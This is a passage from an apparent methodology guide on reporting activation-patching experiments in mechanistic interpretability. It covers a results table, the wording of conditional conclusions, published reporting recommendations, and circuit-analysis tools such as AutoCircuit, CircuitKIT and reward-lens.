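| 4 | roles swapped | noising | probability | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.09 | unclear |
| 5 | new names | denoising | logit difference | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.29 | supports |
| 6 | new names | denoising | probability | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.10 | supports |
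| 7 | new names | noising | logit difference | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.04 | contradicts |
| 8 | new names | noising | probability | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 | contradicts |
| 9 | Gaussian noise | denoising | logit difference | – | – | discarded |
| 10 | Gaussian noise | denoising | probability | – | – | discarded |
| 11 | Gaussian noise | noising | logit difference | – | – | discarded |
| 12 | Gaussian noise | noising | probability | – | – | discarded |

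A note under the table should give the settings that all rows share, such as the model, the templates, the number of prompts and the token positions, and explain the discards. Here, the model still preferred "Mary" on 71 of the 100 noisy prompts, so the corruption had failed by the rule set in advance. Without the last four rows, a reader wouldn't know that the experimenter had tried noise.

The table should also include software errors. In Mahale's study, a ranking objective crashed in all 220 of its runs because of an error in the library. He left the library unchanged, reported the failure, and checked that nothing else had failed.

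### Wording a conclusion that holds only sometimes

"Head H supports the correct answer (effect 0.21)" would be misleading, because it reports only the primary specification. "The result held in five of eight specifications" is not much better, because it treats the specifications as votes and doesn't say which ones disagreed. A more useful conclusion names the conditions:

> Restoring head H moves the model towards "Mary" by more than 5% of the gap, with both usable corruptions and both metrics. Corrupting H has a clear effect of that size only when the names swap roles and we measure logit difference. With new names, the effect is below 5%. H can therefore promote the right answer, but we can't say the model depends on it. We did not test whether other heads compensate when H is corrupted.

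The last sentence matters because a backup is only one possible explanation for rows 7 and 8. The abstract should state the same conditions. If it says only that "head H moves the name to the output", most readers won't learn about the exceptions.

### Published recommendations

The published recommendations cover different parts of this procedure. Heimersheim and Nanda focus on the individual experiment. They recommend one large table with many metrics, a range of corrupted prompts, and a patching direction that suits the question. They don't discuss margins of error, and they let the experimenter decide how much of the table to publish.

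Méloux and colleagues focus on uncertainty and recommend that every paper on circuits report two measures of stability from a bootstrap: the average overlap between circuits, and the standard deviation of the circuit error divided by its mean. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, vary the strength of the intervention, and report when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. Miller and colleagues recommend describing the ablation precisely and reporting the worst case as well as the average.

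Mahale's protocol is for someone who has to submit a claim to a regulator. He sets out five steps:

1. List the choices and the options for each, with a published source for every option.
2. Publish the program that turns a circuit into a claim. It must be deterministic, so a language model can't do this job.
3. Compute the modal share and the flip rate.
4. Compare the modal share with a tolerance.
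5. Report both figures, how many specifications each option lost, and a breakdown of every pooled statistic.

The protocol is easy to apply because the regulator doesn't have to decide which options are right. But this also means that a poor option counts as much as a good one. A primary specification and a reason for each alternative would help with this. Another problem is that the company submitting the claim writes the list. It must give a source for each option, so it can't invent them, but it can leave out those that would contradict its claim. An outside reviewer could help catch these omissions.

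*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of outside review in which researchers collect meta-analyses and criticism of published results on a shared platform, then use that record to develop auditing guidelines. Part of the motivation, according to Mahale, is a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found both partly right but not comparable. A shared record might settle such a case, which no single paper's table can do. This is still only a proposal, and Lan and colleagues say that the platform depends on active users, which it doesn't yet have.

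These recommendations are compatible, and researchers can meet most of them by publishing one data file with the effect of every patch on every prompt under every specification. Others can then compute new intervals, leave out options they consider unsound, and compare the results with their own.

### What the software automates

Miller and colleagues' AutoCircuit library quickly patches large numbers of edges. It supports zero, mean and resample ablation and includes several algorithms for finding circuits. In a test on a tiny two-layer model, it ran ACDC significantly faster than that algorithm's official code. It doesn't cover choosing which specifications to compare or determining what claim a circuit supports, so Mahale had to add those parts.

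CircuitKIT, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe, automates more of the checks. It offers thirteen discovery algorithms, six of which its developers have tested on several families of models. A single command then evaluates a circuit in six ways:

- patching everything outside it with corrupted activations;
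- ablating everything outside it with zeros or means;
- repeating the search on new samples of prompts;
- changing how the prompts are corrupted or worded;
- comparing it with random and weight-based selections of the same size;
- applying it to a related task.

CircuitKIT can also check a dataset before the search begins, for instance to see whether paired prompts have the same number of tokens and whether the model usually answers correctly. It marks a normalised score as invalid when the denominator is too close to zero.

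However, the first two evaluations both keep the circuit intact and overwrite the rest, so neither can reveal a backup missing from the circuit. The stability figures also need careful interpretation, because Seth and colleagues describe circuits from EAP and its variants as highly stable across samples, whereas Méloux and colleagues often found low overlap. CircuitKIT scores whole components or neurons, while Méloux and colleagues compared edges, which may explain part of the difference.

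*reward-lens* applies noising, denoising and zero ablation to reward models, and users can switch between them by changing one setting. It patches whole attention or MLP layers rather than single heads. An optional check measures how far each patched activation is from those on ordinary inputs, relative to their usual spread. It flags a patch as suspect if both the distance and the patch's effect are large. A patch that passes could still work through an abnormal pathway, as Liu and Chen's experiments showed.
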